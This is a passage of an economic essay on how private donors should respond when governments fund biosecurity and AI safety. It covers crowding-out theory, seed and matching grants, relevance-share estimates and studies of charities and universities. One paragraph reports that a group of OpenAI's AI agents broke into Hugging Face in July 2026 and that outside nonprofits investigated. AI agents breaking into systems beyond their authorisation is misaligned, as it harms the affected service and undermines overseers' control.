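With a grant of 7 million, a donor who expects no help from the others will pay the last 3 million herself, so it no longer makes sense for everyone to give nothing. A grant of 6 million would be just enough. A grant of 2 million might be wasted, and a grant of 10 million would leave nothing for donors to fund.

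Whether the 7 million crowds private money in or out depends on what would have happened without it. If the donors would have given nothing, the grant raises private giving from zero to 3 million. If they would have agreed to share the full cost, the grant lowers private giving from 10 million to 3 million, and the centre would have opened anyway. An observer who sees a state grant followed by a private gift cannot tell which case occurred.

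Experiments support the basic idea. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households on behalf of a university and varied the share of the campaign's goal that they said was already funded. When this share rose from 10 to 67 per cent, contributions rose nearly sixfold. *Seeds to Succeed*, a laboratory study by Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2011), found support for Andreoni's theory when the fixed cost was high enough. Neither experiment shows that the seed money has to come from the state.

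In the university campaign, a promise to refund donors if the appeal fell short also raised contributions. The three donors could use the same approach, with each pledging 4 million on condition that the others cover the rest. This is much easier for a handful of foundations whose staff know one another than for thousands of households. So in a field with few funders, a state grant that only solves a coordination problem may be paying for something the funders could have arranged themselves.

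The argument is stronger when a project costs more than all the private donors together would pay. If the centre were a high-security laboratory costing 50 million, the same three donors would still be 38 million short even if they agreed perfectly. Once the state has paid the 38 million, a private grant of 200,000 for an experiment becomes useful because the researcher it funds has somewhere to work. A large computing cluster for AI safety research could have the same effect. In these cases, even a foundation that cares only about marginal value should give more after the state has paid. The seed argument is very weak for much policy research, which needs little more than salaries and a few desks.

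### Matching and pooled funds

Matching lowers the price a donor pays for work. If an agency matches a foundation's gifts one for one, each unit the foundation gives funds two units of work. The foundation with a budget of 100 and five equally good causes gave 20 to each. If the state pays a flat 20 to one of them, the foundation cuts its own grant there to 4, and the cause has 24. If the state instead matches the foundation's gifts to that cause one for one, the foundation still gives 20, the state again spends 20, and the cause has 40.

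The foundation keeps its grant at 20 because two effects cancel. Each unit it gives buys twice as much work, but the cause already has twice as much money, so with logarithmic value each further unit of work is worth half as much. If value grew with the square root of funding, which flattens out more slowly, the foundation would raise its grant to 33.3. If value flattened out faster than the logarithm, it would give less than 20. A match therefore draws in more money only where a lot of good work remains to be funded.

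A donor should also check whether the agency's money depends on the gift. If the agency has set aside 20 for the field and will spend it there whatever the foundation does, the foundation's gift brings in nothing extra, even if a press release calls the money a match. The agency may also combine a match with a flat grant. Hagen (2024), in *Strategic interaction in the market for charitable donations*, finds that the match's effect then depends on whether the flat grant is larger or smaller than the charities' fixed costs.

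Joining a pooled government fund can save a foundation the cost of choosing projects. Suppose a foundation with no AI staff sets aside 2 million a year for AI safety. Acting alone, it would spend 500,000 on finding and checking projects, leaving 1.5 million for research. If it joins a government fund that already employs reviewers and charges nothing for them, the whole 2 million goes to research. To do as well alone, it would have to choose projects a third better per unit of money than the fund's.

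This is a good reason for a new funder to join a programme such as the UK's Alignment Project. It is a weaker reason for a specialist funder, which already employs reviewers and would give up some control over what its money supports. The specialist might still join to get access to the agency's data or experts, or to keep the programme focused on the problems the specialist thinks are most important.

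### Objections

The state may pick organisations that donors were about to support anyway. A well-run group, for example, can win both public and private grants without either funder influencing the other. Andreoni and the economists Abigail Payne and Sarah Smith tested this using more than 5,000 applications for British lottery grants. A panel scored each application before choosing the winners, and sometimes a charity won while another with a similar or slightly better score lost. Andreoni reports that winning raised a charity's total income and that the data pointed to crowding in, most strongly at charities with incomes below £1 million. That makes it unlikely that the panels were only picking charities that donors would have supported anyway. It doesn't show that the grants worked as signals, though, because most applicants wanted money for distinct new activities, and seed money would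 have had a similar effect.

A signal may also only move gifts from one organisation to another. The lottery comparison cannot rule this out and could overstate the gain. If a donor moves one pound from a losing charity to a winning one, the gap between them grows by two pounds, although she has given nothing extra.

A signal can increase or reduce private giving, depending on what donors believed beforehand. Suppose donors fund any organisation they think more likely than not to be good, and they know which applicants the agency rejected. In an obscure field, they might think each of 100 organisations has a 30 per cent chance of being good. They would fund none before the agency's decisions and the 32 grant winners afterwards. In a moderately trusted field, they might put each organisation's chance at 60 per cent and fund all 100. If the agency then funds 44, the chance for each of the 56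 it rejected falls to 43 per cent. Donors stop funding those 56, which cuts private giving by more than half.

Moving a gift can still do good if the money goes to a better organisation or cause. A foundation with a fixed budget that follows a government into AI safety has to cut something else, so whether the move does good depends on what it cuts.

State backing can also put off donors who distrust the government of the day. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an organisation is good, and believes that ministers reward loyalty, funding 60 per cent of poor organisations and only 20 per cent of good ones. If the organisation receives a grant, she should lower her estimate to about 13 per cent. De Wit and colleagues mention the hypothesis that crowding out is most likely in the United States and other English-speaking countries, partly because people there are more critical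 of government intervention, but they say that researchers have not tested it enough.

An agency can reduce this distrust by letting independent reviewers decide and publishing their reasons, and an organisation can reduce it by taking money from more than one government. Heutel points out that charities usually advertise their government grants, which they would be unlikely to do if the grants discouraged donors. This is fair evidence about the average donor to the average charity, but it is less reassuring for a group that depends on two or three large donors, because one of them may dislike the government enough to stop giving.

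## The view that states and donors pay for different things

Some people think donors should stay and pay for what the state does not. They point out that a government can spend a billion dollars a year on biosecurity and almost nothing on the work that a particular foundation supports. In their view, donors can therefore learn very little about the marginal value of their grants from the size of a public budget.

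Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on giving, takes this view of biosecurity. Its donor guide, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, argues that governments and traditional foundations spend billions on health security but neglect the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic that could bring down modern civilisation. Founders Pledge estimates that less than 2 per cent of government health security money is relevant to preventing such events.

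One reason is how governments choose what to buy. According to Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell*, the US government and some foundations have traditionally listed likely pathogens and developed countermeasures against each. This works for a known disease, but an attacker can choose a pathogen that isn't on the list. Founders Pledge prefers defences that should work against almost any pathogen, such as better protective equipment and germicidal ultraviolet light for indoor air. A state that stockpiles another vaccine does not replace a donor who funds research on germicidal light, even though both are spending on biosecurity.

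### The relevance share

The relevance share, θ, is the fraction of a government budget that funds the same work the donor would pay for. If private donors give *P* and the state spends *S*, total funding for that work is *P* + θ*S*.

The argument from neglectedness assumed that the good done grows with the logarithm of funding. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that this is roughly true in fields with many unlike problems, such as research or lobbying for policy changes. If so, the marginal value of private money is proportional to

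1/(*P* + θ*S*).

When *P* is 10 million and *S* is 1 billion, lowering θ from 1 to 0.01 makes the next private dollar about fifty times as valuable.

| Relevance share θ | Relevant state money (million) | All relevant money (million) | Value of the next private dollar, relative to θ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 100 | 110 | 9.2 |
| 2% | 20 | 30 | 33.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 50.5 |
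| 0% | 0 | 10 | 101.0 |

The fifty-fold figure depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grants as logarithmic by default but used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. According to the post, that curve has an exponent of 0.375, which makes marginal value proportional to 1/(*P* + θ*S*)^0.375. With this curve, the same change in θ raises the value of the next private dollar only about fourfold. Nobody knows which curve fits biosecurity, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

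A donor responding to a new programme also needs to know the relevance share of the new money, which can differ greatly from that of the old budget. If θ is 1 per cent for the old budget and the state adds 100 million, half of it for the donor's own kind of work, relevant funding rises from 20 million to 70 million. The next private dollar then loses more than two-thirds of its value, although the state's budget has grown by only a tenth.

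A small share of a very large budget can still be a lot of money. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a forum post written under contract for Open Philanthropy, puts worldwide government spending on biosecurity at up to $100 billion a year and private philanthropy at about $1 billion. Perhaps 4 per cent of the philanthropic money, or $40 million, goes to work aimed at the worst cases. Two per cent of $100 billion is $2 billion, fifty times as much. The comparison is rough, because the two sources define the field differently and both figures for the state are upper limits. But it counts against a former senior American policymaker's claim to Founders Pledge that "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded." The post's author guesses that governments, especially the US government, provide most of the money aimed specifically at global catastrophic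 biological risks.

Gregory Lewis reached a similar order of magnitude in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a profile for people choosing careers. He started from biosecurity spending in the billions and cut it to about $1 billion a year with what he called a "guesstimated quality adjustment". This adjustment reflects his judgement of both what people spend the money on and how well they spend it, so it isn't quite an estimate of θ.

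### Complements and substitutes

The formula treats state and private money as substitutes. It assumes that each relevant state dollar does what a private dollar would have done, and so makes the next private dollar less valuable. But the two can also be complements, where more of one makes the other more useful. For example, the state might build a laboratory and private donors might then pay for its researchers, or an agency might need outside experts whom donors could fund.

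If the state's presence makes private work *m* times as useful, the marginal value of private money is proportional to *m*/(*P* + θ*S*), compared with 1/*P* before the state arrived. The state's arrival therefore raises the value of private money only if *m* is greater than 1 + θ*S*/*P*. With the numbers in the table, *m* has to exceed 2 when θ is 1 per cent and 11 when θ is 10 per cent.

If a nonprofit develops a test for dangerous abilities in AI models, there might be a 10 per cent chance that anyone will act on the result when no agency exists, and a 40 per cent chance when an agency has the power to delay a release. In that example, *m* is 4. That is high enough to make complementarity a good argument for staying when the state does little of the donor's own work. It is far too low when the state does a lot of that work, so the argument is much weaker then.

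Alexander Berger thinks philanthropy should pay for public goods in AI safety until governments are ready to regulate, because governments move more slowly and companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub for software developers, and OpenAI asked two outside organisations to analyse what had happened. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start and had granted $36 million the previous November. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

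Redwood's part in the investigation is decent evidence that donors can build expertise before anyone else will pay for it, but weaker evidence that the state could not have done the same. It also shows that private experts lack the power to enter a company uninvited. Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, another nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, but only because OpenAI had invited them. The same skills would be more useful if a regulator had the power to enter.

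The two sectors still compete for people. If a well-funded nonprofit hires the best researcher from a government institute that already struggles to keep staff, private money has weakened the institute it was supposed to complement.

Donors can also try to raise θ. Founders Pledge recommends advocacy aimed at government budgets, except where a government's interests are unlikely to match the donor's. In the example, moving one percentage point of the state's billion to relevant work adds 10 million, as much as all private donors give. A campaign that costs 1 million and has a one-in-five chance of doing this for one year would bring in 2 million on average. If it succeeds, relevant funding rises from 20 million to 30 million and the value of the next ordinary grant falls by a third, which gives the donor a reason to leave the field.

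### What the state finds hard to buy

Some kinds of work have a low relevance share for reasons that a larger budget won't remove. The examples below are mostly American, and some obstacles are stronger than others.

Criticism of the government is the clearest case. Governments do pay some of their critics, such as the auditors at the US Government Accountability Office, who regularly find fault with federal agencies. But those auditors answer to Congress, which funds them, while a think tank with a defence ministry grant needs the ministry's officials to renew it. Defence contracts also often require the contractor to get approval before publishing. Critics can stay honest under such terms, but readers will have trouble telling whether they have.

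US federal rules forbid grantees to charge lobbying costs to a federal grant, which stops an agency from using taxpayers' money to press Congress for a bigger budget. Tax law also penalises foundations for earmarking grants for lobbying, but they may give general support to charities that do some, and individual donors face fewer limits. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, try to influence AI companies' work through research, policy advocacy "and even lobbying".

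Private money may be a flawed substitute here. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards and does not have to name its donors. It had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to political committees that can spend without limit on campaign advertisements. The only donor it had disclosed was Anthropic, an AI company, which gave $20 million on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a debate with Berger, Rob Reich said that the more a philanthropist tries to change public policy, the greater the danger of becoming a plutocratic force in a democracy. His worry applies to this work more than to any other on the list.

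Officials also find it hard to work with hostile countries. An official who meets a rival's nuclear planners speaks for her government, so when relations are bad and a meeting would be most useful, either side may have to refuse it. Legislatures sometimes forbid contact. Since 2011, for example, the US Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special authorisation. Academics and retired officials can talk without committing their governments to anything. In 2023, Founders Pledge gave $200,000 to the Pacific Forum, a research institute, for nuclear dialogues between Americans and Chinese. Private donors' advantage is only one of degree, because governments also pay for some unofficial talks and donors must still obey sanctions law.

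Core support is difficult for governments to provide because an agency has to show auditors that public money bought what the legislature approved. Under US rules, each cost charged to a federal award must belong to that award. A research group therefore can't easily use such a grant to build up a reserve, or to hire someone promising before deciding what she will work on. A foundation can give the group money without these restrictions.

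Governments also find it harder than donors to fund early ideas that sound absurd. A minister has to defend spending to voters and opponents, and a review panel for a new subject needs experts who may not exist yet. About a decade ago, Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to reduce AI risk. Berger recalls that people at the time asked why anyone would care. Some public agencies do fund long shots, notably the US defence research agency DARPA, though for military purposes.

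This last gap closes once the idea becomes respectable, and Berger's point about regulators who are not yet ready holds only until they are. His other argument has no such time limit. He told Smith that philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but won't win a majority of voters, and in the Asterisk debate he gave the example of a malaria vaccine, whose beneficiaries do not vote in American elections. Much of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe also goes to foreigners and to people not yet born. A donor who relies on Berger's argument about timing should plan to leave when the regulators are ready, but his argument about voters could justify staying indefinitely.

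### Why donors should distrust the argument

Donors should be suspicious of this view because it never gives them a reason to leave a field. No state funds everything, so a foundation can always find a gap by describing its work more narrowly. If the government starts paying for pathogen detection, the foundation can say it funds detection of *engineered* pathogens. If the government pays for that too, the foundation can say it funds detection of engineered fungi. With each step, θ moves closer to zero and the formula gives a higher value.

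Leaving out importance is a mistake, because importance usually shrinks as an area of work is described more narrowly. Work on detecting engineered fungi, for example, may have no funding because officials overlooked it or because it would do very little good.

Donors also gain from believing that they are irreplaceable. Founders Pledge runs a fund that takes donations for the work its guide recommends. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the guide, managed that fund and later joined Open Philanthropy, according to the biography published with the guide. One of the guide's two outside reviewers worked for Open Philanthropy and the other for Effective Giving, which also funds biosecurity. All three therefore worked for organisations whose case for giving is stronger when θ is low, though they know the field well and their incentives do not show that the 2 per cent figure is wrong. Agency officials have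 the opposite incentive, because they look better if more of their budget counts as protection against catastrophe.

Few independent figures exist to settle the matter. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) criticized American agencies for requesting biodefense money separately and the White House budget office for giving Congress no analysis of the total. The forum post on biosecurity philanthropy calls trying to define which spending is relevant "a doomed project". Its author thought the figures could be wrong by a factor of about five, allowing for doubts about the definition. A reader also pointed out that the author had mistaken a five-year US budget request for a single year's spending, which made the American share of government biosecurity spending look like 90 per cent when it was nearer 25.

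### Estimating the share line by line

Defenders of the view can reply that a donor doesn't need one figure for the whole field. She can estimate how much of each line in the relevant agency's budget pays for the work she would fund, then add up the amounts. An invented budget of 1 billion shows how this works.

| Budget line | Budget (million) | Share that does the donor's work | Relevant money (million) |
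|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and drugs for listed pathogens | 600 | 0–5% | 0–30 |
| Disease surveillance | 250 | 2–20% | 5–50 |
| Hospital preparedness | 130 | 0–10% | 0–13 |
| Detection of unknown pathogens | 20 | 50–100% | 10–20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.5–11.3% | 15–113 |

If private donors give 10 million, total relevant funding is between 25 million and 123 million, so the value of the next private dollar is uncertain by a factor of about five. A donor can still choose if the best alternative is clearly better, or clearly worse, at both ends of that range.

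Three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from vaccines and surveillance, which the donor would be tempted to dismiss as other people's work. Research on a vaccine for a known virus may produce methods that also help against an unknown one. In a budget line of 600 million, even a small overlap outweighs the whole detection programme, so a donor should spend most of her effort on the large budget lines that seem irrelevant. She should also ask someone who doesn't depend on her grants to do the scoring, and write down in advance which budget changes would make her leave.

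### Where the three views part

When the state starts funding a field, some people want donors to leave, some want them to follow the state in, and others want them to stay and fill gaps. These people disagree about how donors respond to state funding, and so about how much good work would go unfunded if one more foundation left. They also disagree about the size of θ, which measures how much of the donor's work the state does. Donors have a reason to leave if the state does most of their work, but little has changed for them if it does hardly any.

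The remaining dispute is whether a donor's presence or exit changes what the state spends. If the state spends less because a donor gives, which is called reverse crowding out, total funding rises by less than the donation. But if a private grant of 100 pays for a pilot that leads the agency to add 300, total funding rises by 400. And if the agency takes a foundation's exit as a sign that the work no longer matters, the work could lose far more than the foundation's own grants.

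## What studies of charities and universities found

Since the 1970s, economists have measured how donors respond to government funding, with conflicting results. De Wit and Bekkers (2017) pooled the existing estimates in *Government support and charitable donations*. About two-thirds were negative, meaning that private giving was lower where government support was higher, and the other third were positive.

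The average estimate depends heavily on the study method. In laboratory experiments, an extra dollar of government support is associated with 64 cents less in private donations, and de Wit and colleagues give a narrow margin of error, from 58 to 70 cents. In data on real charities and donors, an extra dollar is associated with 6 cents more in donations.

*The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* (Lu, 2016) combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and found a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.06 between grants and donations. Strong crowding out in some places and strong crowding in elsewhere would also average to nearly zero, so Lu goes too far in suggesting that the whole debate might be unfounded. Lu's own analysis shows that results vary with the type of charity and with how well each study accounts for good charities attracting both grants and donations.

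An overall effect near zero can combine opposite effects, even within one set of charities. Gayle (2024), in *The extent to which government grants to nonprofit organizations crowd-out or crowd-in*, cites work by the economist Arthur Brooks in which grants reduced the average gift but increased the number of donors, so total donations hardly changed. This is unlikely in a field with thirteen funders, because there are not many new donors to make up for a large funder that gives less.

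Part of the gap between the two averages arises because laboratory subjects can see the tax and are in small groups, both of which strengthen crowding out. Laboratory subjects are also not approached by fundraisers, whereas real charities can change how hard they ask for donations. Studies of real charities, in turn, are biased towards finding crowding in, and many of the older ones did not correct for this.

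### Laboratory experiments

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) tried to create the conditions most likely to produce complete crowding out. He put 108 students into groups of three and let each invest up to seven tokens a round in a group fund. A table showed how many cents they would earn from every combination of investments. Students who considered only their own earnings, and expected the others to do the same, would invest three tokens each, although each would earn more if all three invested six.

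Other students faced the same payoffs but had to invest their first two tokens, like a tax. If they had fully offset the tax, they would have invested as much in total as the untaxed students. They invested 0.57 tokens more, which means they offset 1.43 of the two tokens and crowding out was 71.5 per cent. Crowding out rose to 84 per cent in the last round that each group played together, when nobody could gain by encouraging the others to cooperate later.

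Crowding out fell short of 100 per cent partly because students who would have invested nothing had to invest at least two tokens. But it is striking that the tax raised the total even though the fund had no charitable purpose.

In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) studied giving to a real cause by pairing each of 85 students with a different child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum for the child's books, and the student could add any part of the $40 or $46 they had been given. Nobody else contributed, so the student controlled the total.

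The researchers then raised the foundation's gift by $6 and cut the student's own money by $6, as a tax would. When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10, crowding out was 94 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from complete. When it rose from $28 to $34, crowding out was 77 per cent. A child who already has plenty of books gains less from another, so warm glow, which does not depend on what the foundation gives, makes up more of the reason to give.

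The students also made choices in which the foundation gave more but their own money stayed the same. A philanthropic foundation that pays no tax towards a state programme is in a similar position. The table shows crowding out in both cases, adjusted for students who gave everything or nothing.

| Who pays for the increase | Foundation gives little | Foundation gives more |
|---|---|---|
| The student, through a "tax" | 97% | 82% |
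| Someone else | 64% | 42% |

So even well-informed donors offset only about half of the money when it cost them nothing. But the students are only loosely comparable to a real foundation, because they could keep whatever they did not give.

The students behind these averages also had very different motives. The researchers estimated that 37 of the 85 cared only about how many books the child received, while eight gave purely for the warm glow. The mix of motives matters in a field with thousands of donors, but where one donor dominates, that donor's motive matters much more.

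Crowding out also depends on whether donors know about the tax. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues cite an experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston in which crowding out was either zero or complete, depending on how the experimenters described the tax, even though the money was the same. Foundation staff read agency budgets, so they are more like the subjects who noticed the tax.

### Good charities attract both kinds of money

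Outside the laboratory, comparing charities that receive large government grants with charities that don't does not reliably show how grants affect donations, because the same cause can raise both. A disaster brings in both donations and public money, as the Red Cross example showed. Voters and donors are also often the same people. If the residents of a city care about homelessness, they give to shelters and elect politicians who fund shelters. A simple comparison will then suggest crowding in, even if every donor would give less after seeing a grant.

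One remedy is to find what economists call an instrument, something that changes government grants but has no other connection with donations. Abigail Payne introduced this approach to the literature in 1998, using total government payments to individuals in each American state. When those payments change, grants to local charities tend to change too, for reasons that have little to do with how good any one charity is. When she counted only the part of each grant that the state-wide total predicted, her estimate of crowding out rose from about zero to about 50 per cent.

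Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied government grants and donations using tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities that provided social services such as food, housing and job training. In a simple comparison, each extra dollar of grants went with 2.5 cents more in donations. When they used how long the state's members of Congress had served as an instrument for grants, each extra dollar went with about 76 cents less in donations.

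The second estimate is better founded but imprecise. Its standard error is 30 cents, so the usual 95 per cent range runs from about 18 cents to $1.34. It also depends on which charities are in the sample. When Andreoni and Payne left out charities concerned with crime and the law, crowding out fell to 55 per cent. When they added environmental charities, it rose to 126 per cent, then fell to 72 per cent when they removed the conservation groups among them. A small and unusual group of organisations can therefore move the estimate by about 50 percentage points, which is a reason for caution in applying it to nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety, since these fields are also small and unusual.

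The instrument is a little odd because politicians' seniority went with smaller grants in these data, whereas one would expect senior politicians to secure more money for their home areas. Andreoni and Payne suggest that money may instead have gone directly to individuals or to programmes the government ran itself, which could be right. But they also say they could explain an effect in either direction, which makes it harder to tell whether seniority affects donations in some other way.

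Correcting for the bias doesn't always turn crowding in into crowding out. A study of nineteenth-century Britain used a county's distance from London as an instrument for its spending on poor relief, because parishes near the capital spent more to stop labourers from moving away. According to IZA World of Labor, counties that spent more on relief also had charities with higher incomes, and this relationship held when the study used the instrument.

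### Charities that stop asking

Andreoni and Payne's study is most useful for explaining why donations fell. A grant can affect donations directly, because donors learn of it and respond, or indirectly, because the charity spends less on fundraising and asks fewer people to give.

They separated donors' own response to a grant from the effect of reduced fundraising by estimating the total change in donations after a grant, the change in the charity's fundraising budget, and the amount each dollar of fundraising brings in. If a $1,000 grant leads a charity to spend $137 less on fundraising, and each of those dollars would have raised between five and six dollars, the charity loses about $772 in donations even if no donor reacts to the grant.

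| What happens after a $1,000 grant | Effect on the charity's money |
|---|---|
| The grant arrives | +$1,000 |
| The charity spends less on fundraising | +$137 |
| Donations fall because it asks less | −$772 |
| Donors give slightly more at any given level of fundraising | +$45 |
| Net gain | +$410 |

Donations fall by $727 in total, and the effect of reduced fundraising alone is larger than that. The small increase in the fourth row is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In other versions of the sample, some donors gave less in response to the grant, but reduced fundraising still explained most of the fall.

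A charity may stop fundraising while it still returns more than five dollars for each dollar spent, whereas a company would continue until the last dollar spent brought in only one. Charity managers cannot keep the surplus, and most would rather spend their time on the charity's work. Rating agencies also mark down charities that spend heavily on fundraising. Andreoni and Payne think managers therefore set a target for the year and stop once they reach it, so a government grant lets them stop sooner.

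The government could therefore require charities to keep up their fundraising as a condition of the grant. On these estimates, a charity that did so would keep its donations and gain the full $1,000, plus the $45. If donors were instead giving less because the grant already paid for what they wanted to fund, more fundraising would achieve much less.

Andreoni and Payne needed a second instrument to measure how much fundraising brings in, and they used the charity's debts and the cost of its premises. They argue that rising bills make a charity ask for more money, while donors know little about its finances. The assumption about donors is plausible for someone who gives $50 after receiving a letter, but much less so for a foundation officer who has read the accounts.

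Gayle's more recent model suggests that the fundraising effect also depends on competition. When charities compete for the same donors, each has to consider what the others will do if it fundraises less, so the loss from reduced fundraising is smaller. Donors' direct response to a grant is then often slightly larger than the fundraising effect. Donors in the model also differ in how they respond, partly according to income and race, so studies of different donors could find opposite results without either being wrong.

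### Lotteries and young charities

Andreoni, Payne and Smith found that winning a British lottery grant raised a charity's total income. Their study does not need an instrument because it compares how the incomes of winners and losers changed after the decision, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups, such as a better reputation. The comparison would still mislead if the winners had already been growing faster, but IZA World of Labor reports that winning was unrelated to earlier trends in income. Andreoni adds that the gain lasted well beyond the year of the award, so it was not just the grant itself passing through the accounts.

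The grants mostly paid for new projects, each costing more than £60,000, so the result is good evidence that one-off funding for expansion need not drive out other income. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a government takes over the running costs of work donors already support.

American lottery money for education comes closer to that second case. Between 1989 and 2009, several states began to set aside lottery revenue for schools and universities. A study described by IZA World of Labor compared residents' donations to education in those states with donations in states that had not set lottery revenue aside for education, and found that private contributions fell by 8 per cent. Advertising seems to explain some of the fall, since some states publicised the contribution more than others and people can respond only to public money they know about.

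Heutel used the same kind of American tax returns as Andreoni and Payne. He found stronger crowding in at younger charities, which fits his signalling explanation. But the same pattern would appear if promising new charities tended to attract officials and donors at the same time. This bias would be smaller for established charities, because their reputations change less from year to year.

Heutel is one of the few economists to have tested reverse crowding out, in which private donations reduce government grants. His estimates in the 2009 version of the paper suggested that this happened, but they were too imprecise to distinguish from no effect, and the published version reports no evidence of one. This is only mildly reassuring to a large foundation. A legislature is unlikely to notice how much an ordinary charity raises, and even less likely to change a budget because of it, but it could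 easily notice that one foundation pays for most of a field.

### What happens when the state cuts

Funding cuts offer another way to avoid the bias, if politicians make them for reasons unconnected with the charities. In the mid-1990s, a new Republican majority in Congress cut the budget of the National Endowment for the Arts by about two-fifths. Dokko (2009), in *Does the NEA Crowd Out Private Charitable Contributions to the Arts?*, used the cut to study arts organisations and found that private donations replaced a substantial part of the lost money. The cut was not prompted by a decline in the organisations' quality or popularity, so the result is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. But Congress had attacked the endowment loudly and publicly, and some donors may have given more in protest. A less publicised cut to a biosecurity programme would not necessarily bring the same response.

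*Heterogeneity in crowding-out* (De Wit, Bekkers and Broese van Groenou, 2017) matched a survey of Dutch donors from 2002 to 2014 with newspaper coverage and the finances of the organisations they gave to. Donations moved in the opposite direction to government support in social services, health and nature conservation, but not in international development. Where donors gave more after government cuts, the extra gifts did not make up for the lost funding.

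The newspaper coverage helps explain this, because it often did not reflect actual changes in government support. Someone who reads that a charity has lost its subsidy may give more even if the subsidy has hardly changed, while donors will not respond to a cut that no newspaper reports. Professional funders have better information, but they too may learn of a cut only when a grantee asks for help.

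Andreoni and Payne's work in the United States and Canada implies that charities ask donors for more when government support falls, which would offset some of the loss. But de Wit and colleagues cite research in Germany by Schubert and Boenigk in which lost public funding started a "starvation cycle". The charities had less to spend on administration and fundraising, and then found it harder to raise money from anyone else. A small research group that loses its only grants manager along with a government contract could have the same problem.

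The advice to leave once the state pays is easier to justify if a foundation expects private donors to make up most of any future government cut. The arts study gives some support for that expectation and the Dutch study gives little, but in neither case had donors left the field entirely before the cut. It would be harder to bring back a funder that has closed its programme and lost its staff than to persuade an existing donor to give more.

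### Universities

Research universities resemble catastrophic risk fields more closely than food banks do. Much of the universities' work has no paying customer, and the people who decide on grants usually know the subject. The evidence on universities leans towards crowding in. Gayle lists Payne's 2001 study of federal research funding and private donations at American universities among those that found crowding in.

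Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016) followed academic fields within American universities in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*. They estimated that a 1 per cent increase in federal research money was associated with a 0.41 per cent increase in research money from nonprofits. Industry money rose slightly more, and state and local government money rose about half as much.

A percentage like this can make the effect sound bigger than it is. Suppose the federal government spends $100 million on a field and nonprofits spend $10 million. Each additional federal dollar then comes with about four cents more from nonprofits, which is crowding in, but only a small amount.

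The researchers compared changes within the same field at the same university, so a chemistry department's fame alone does not distort the result. They also used earlier levels of funding to predict later changes. Neither step fully accounts for sudden excitement about a subject such as gene editing, which gave public agencies and private foundations each a good reason to fund it, whatever the other did. Public money may still draw in private money where a federal grant pays for an expensive laboratory, as in the seed argument.

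Private gifts may be less likely to displace university research grants than general state subsidies. The studies that found private gifts displacing public money examined state subsidies to higher education, which legislators can redirect to other purposes. A research agency that chooses projects through expert review has less freedom to cut a laboratory's grant because a donor has given the laboratory money, though the agency can still decide that a whole subject no longer needs its funding.

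### Foundations respond differently from households

Only one of these studies clearly separates foundations from other donors. In *Crowding Oot*, Andreoni and Payne (2013) used the annual returns of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, covering up to 15 years. These returns list donations from individuals, income from events such as gala dinners, and money from other charities (mostly foundations) on separate lines, whereas American tax returns lump private donations together.

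Total crowding out was between 83 and 98 per cent, and most of it again came from reduced fundraising. Individuals who gave directly gave more in response to government grants. Foundations and other charities gave less, which accounted for about a third of the total fall, or roughly 30 cents for each dollar of public money.

Andreoni and Payne explain the contrast by what each kind of donor knows. Individuals take the grant as a sign of the charity's quality, while foundations already know the charity and mainly notice that their money is now less needed. The signalling model would predict the individuals' response, and the pure model would predict the foundations'. This finding is the best single piece of evidence on how professional funders respond to government grants.

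The study has two weaknesses. The returns show how much a charity spent on fundraising, but not how that spending was split between approaching foundations and approaching individuals. Andreoni and Payne had to assume that each charity divided the money so that the last dollar brought in the same amount from every source. This is hard to reconcile with their own view that charities don't try to raise as much as they can. If the assumption is wrong, some of what looks like a decision by foundations may be charities applying for fewer grants. The sample is also limited to local welfare and community charities, which they chose partly because they expected to find crowding out there.

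They describe the fall in foundation giving as a potential loss to the charitable sector. That seems doubtful, because the data track only the charity that received the government grant and cannot show whether the foundation that cut its support gave the 30 cents to another charity.

Foundations can also affect what other donors do. In *Does Foundation Giving Stimulate or Suppress Private Giving?*, Khovrenkov matched Canadian welfare and community charities with the foundations that supported them. An extra dollar from a foundation was associated with about three more dollars from private donors, which suggests that individuals take a foundation's grant as a recommendation.

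If that is right, a charity could lose four dollars for every dollar a foundation withdraws, including three from other donors. But that is a very large effect, and it may partly reflect that popular charities attract both foundations and individuals. It also depends on the public giving to the charity in the first place. A research group that studies AI systems for signs of deception has few individual donors to lose, although smaller foundations could also withdraw when a large one leaves.

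### What carries over to a few professional donors

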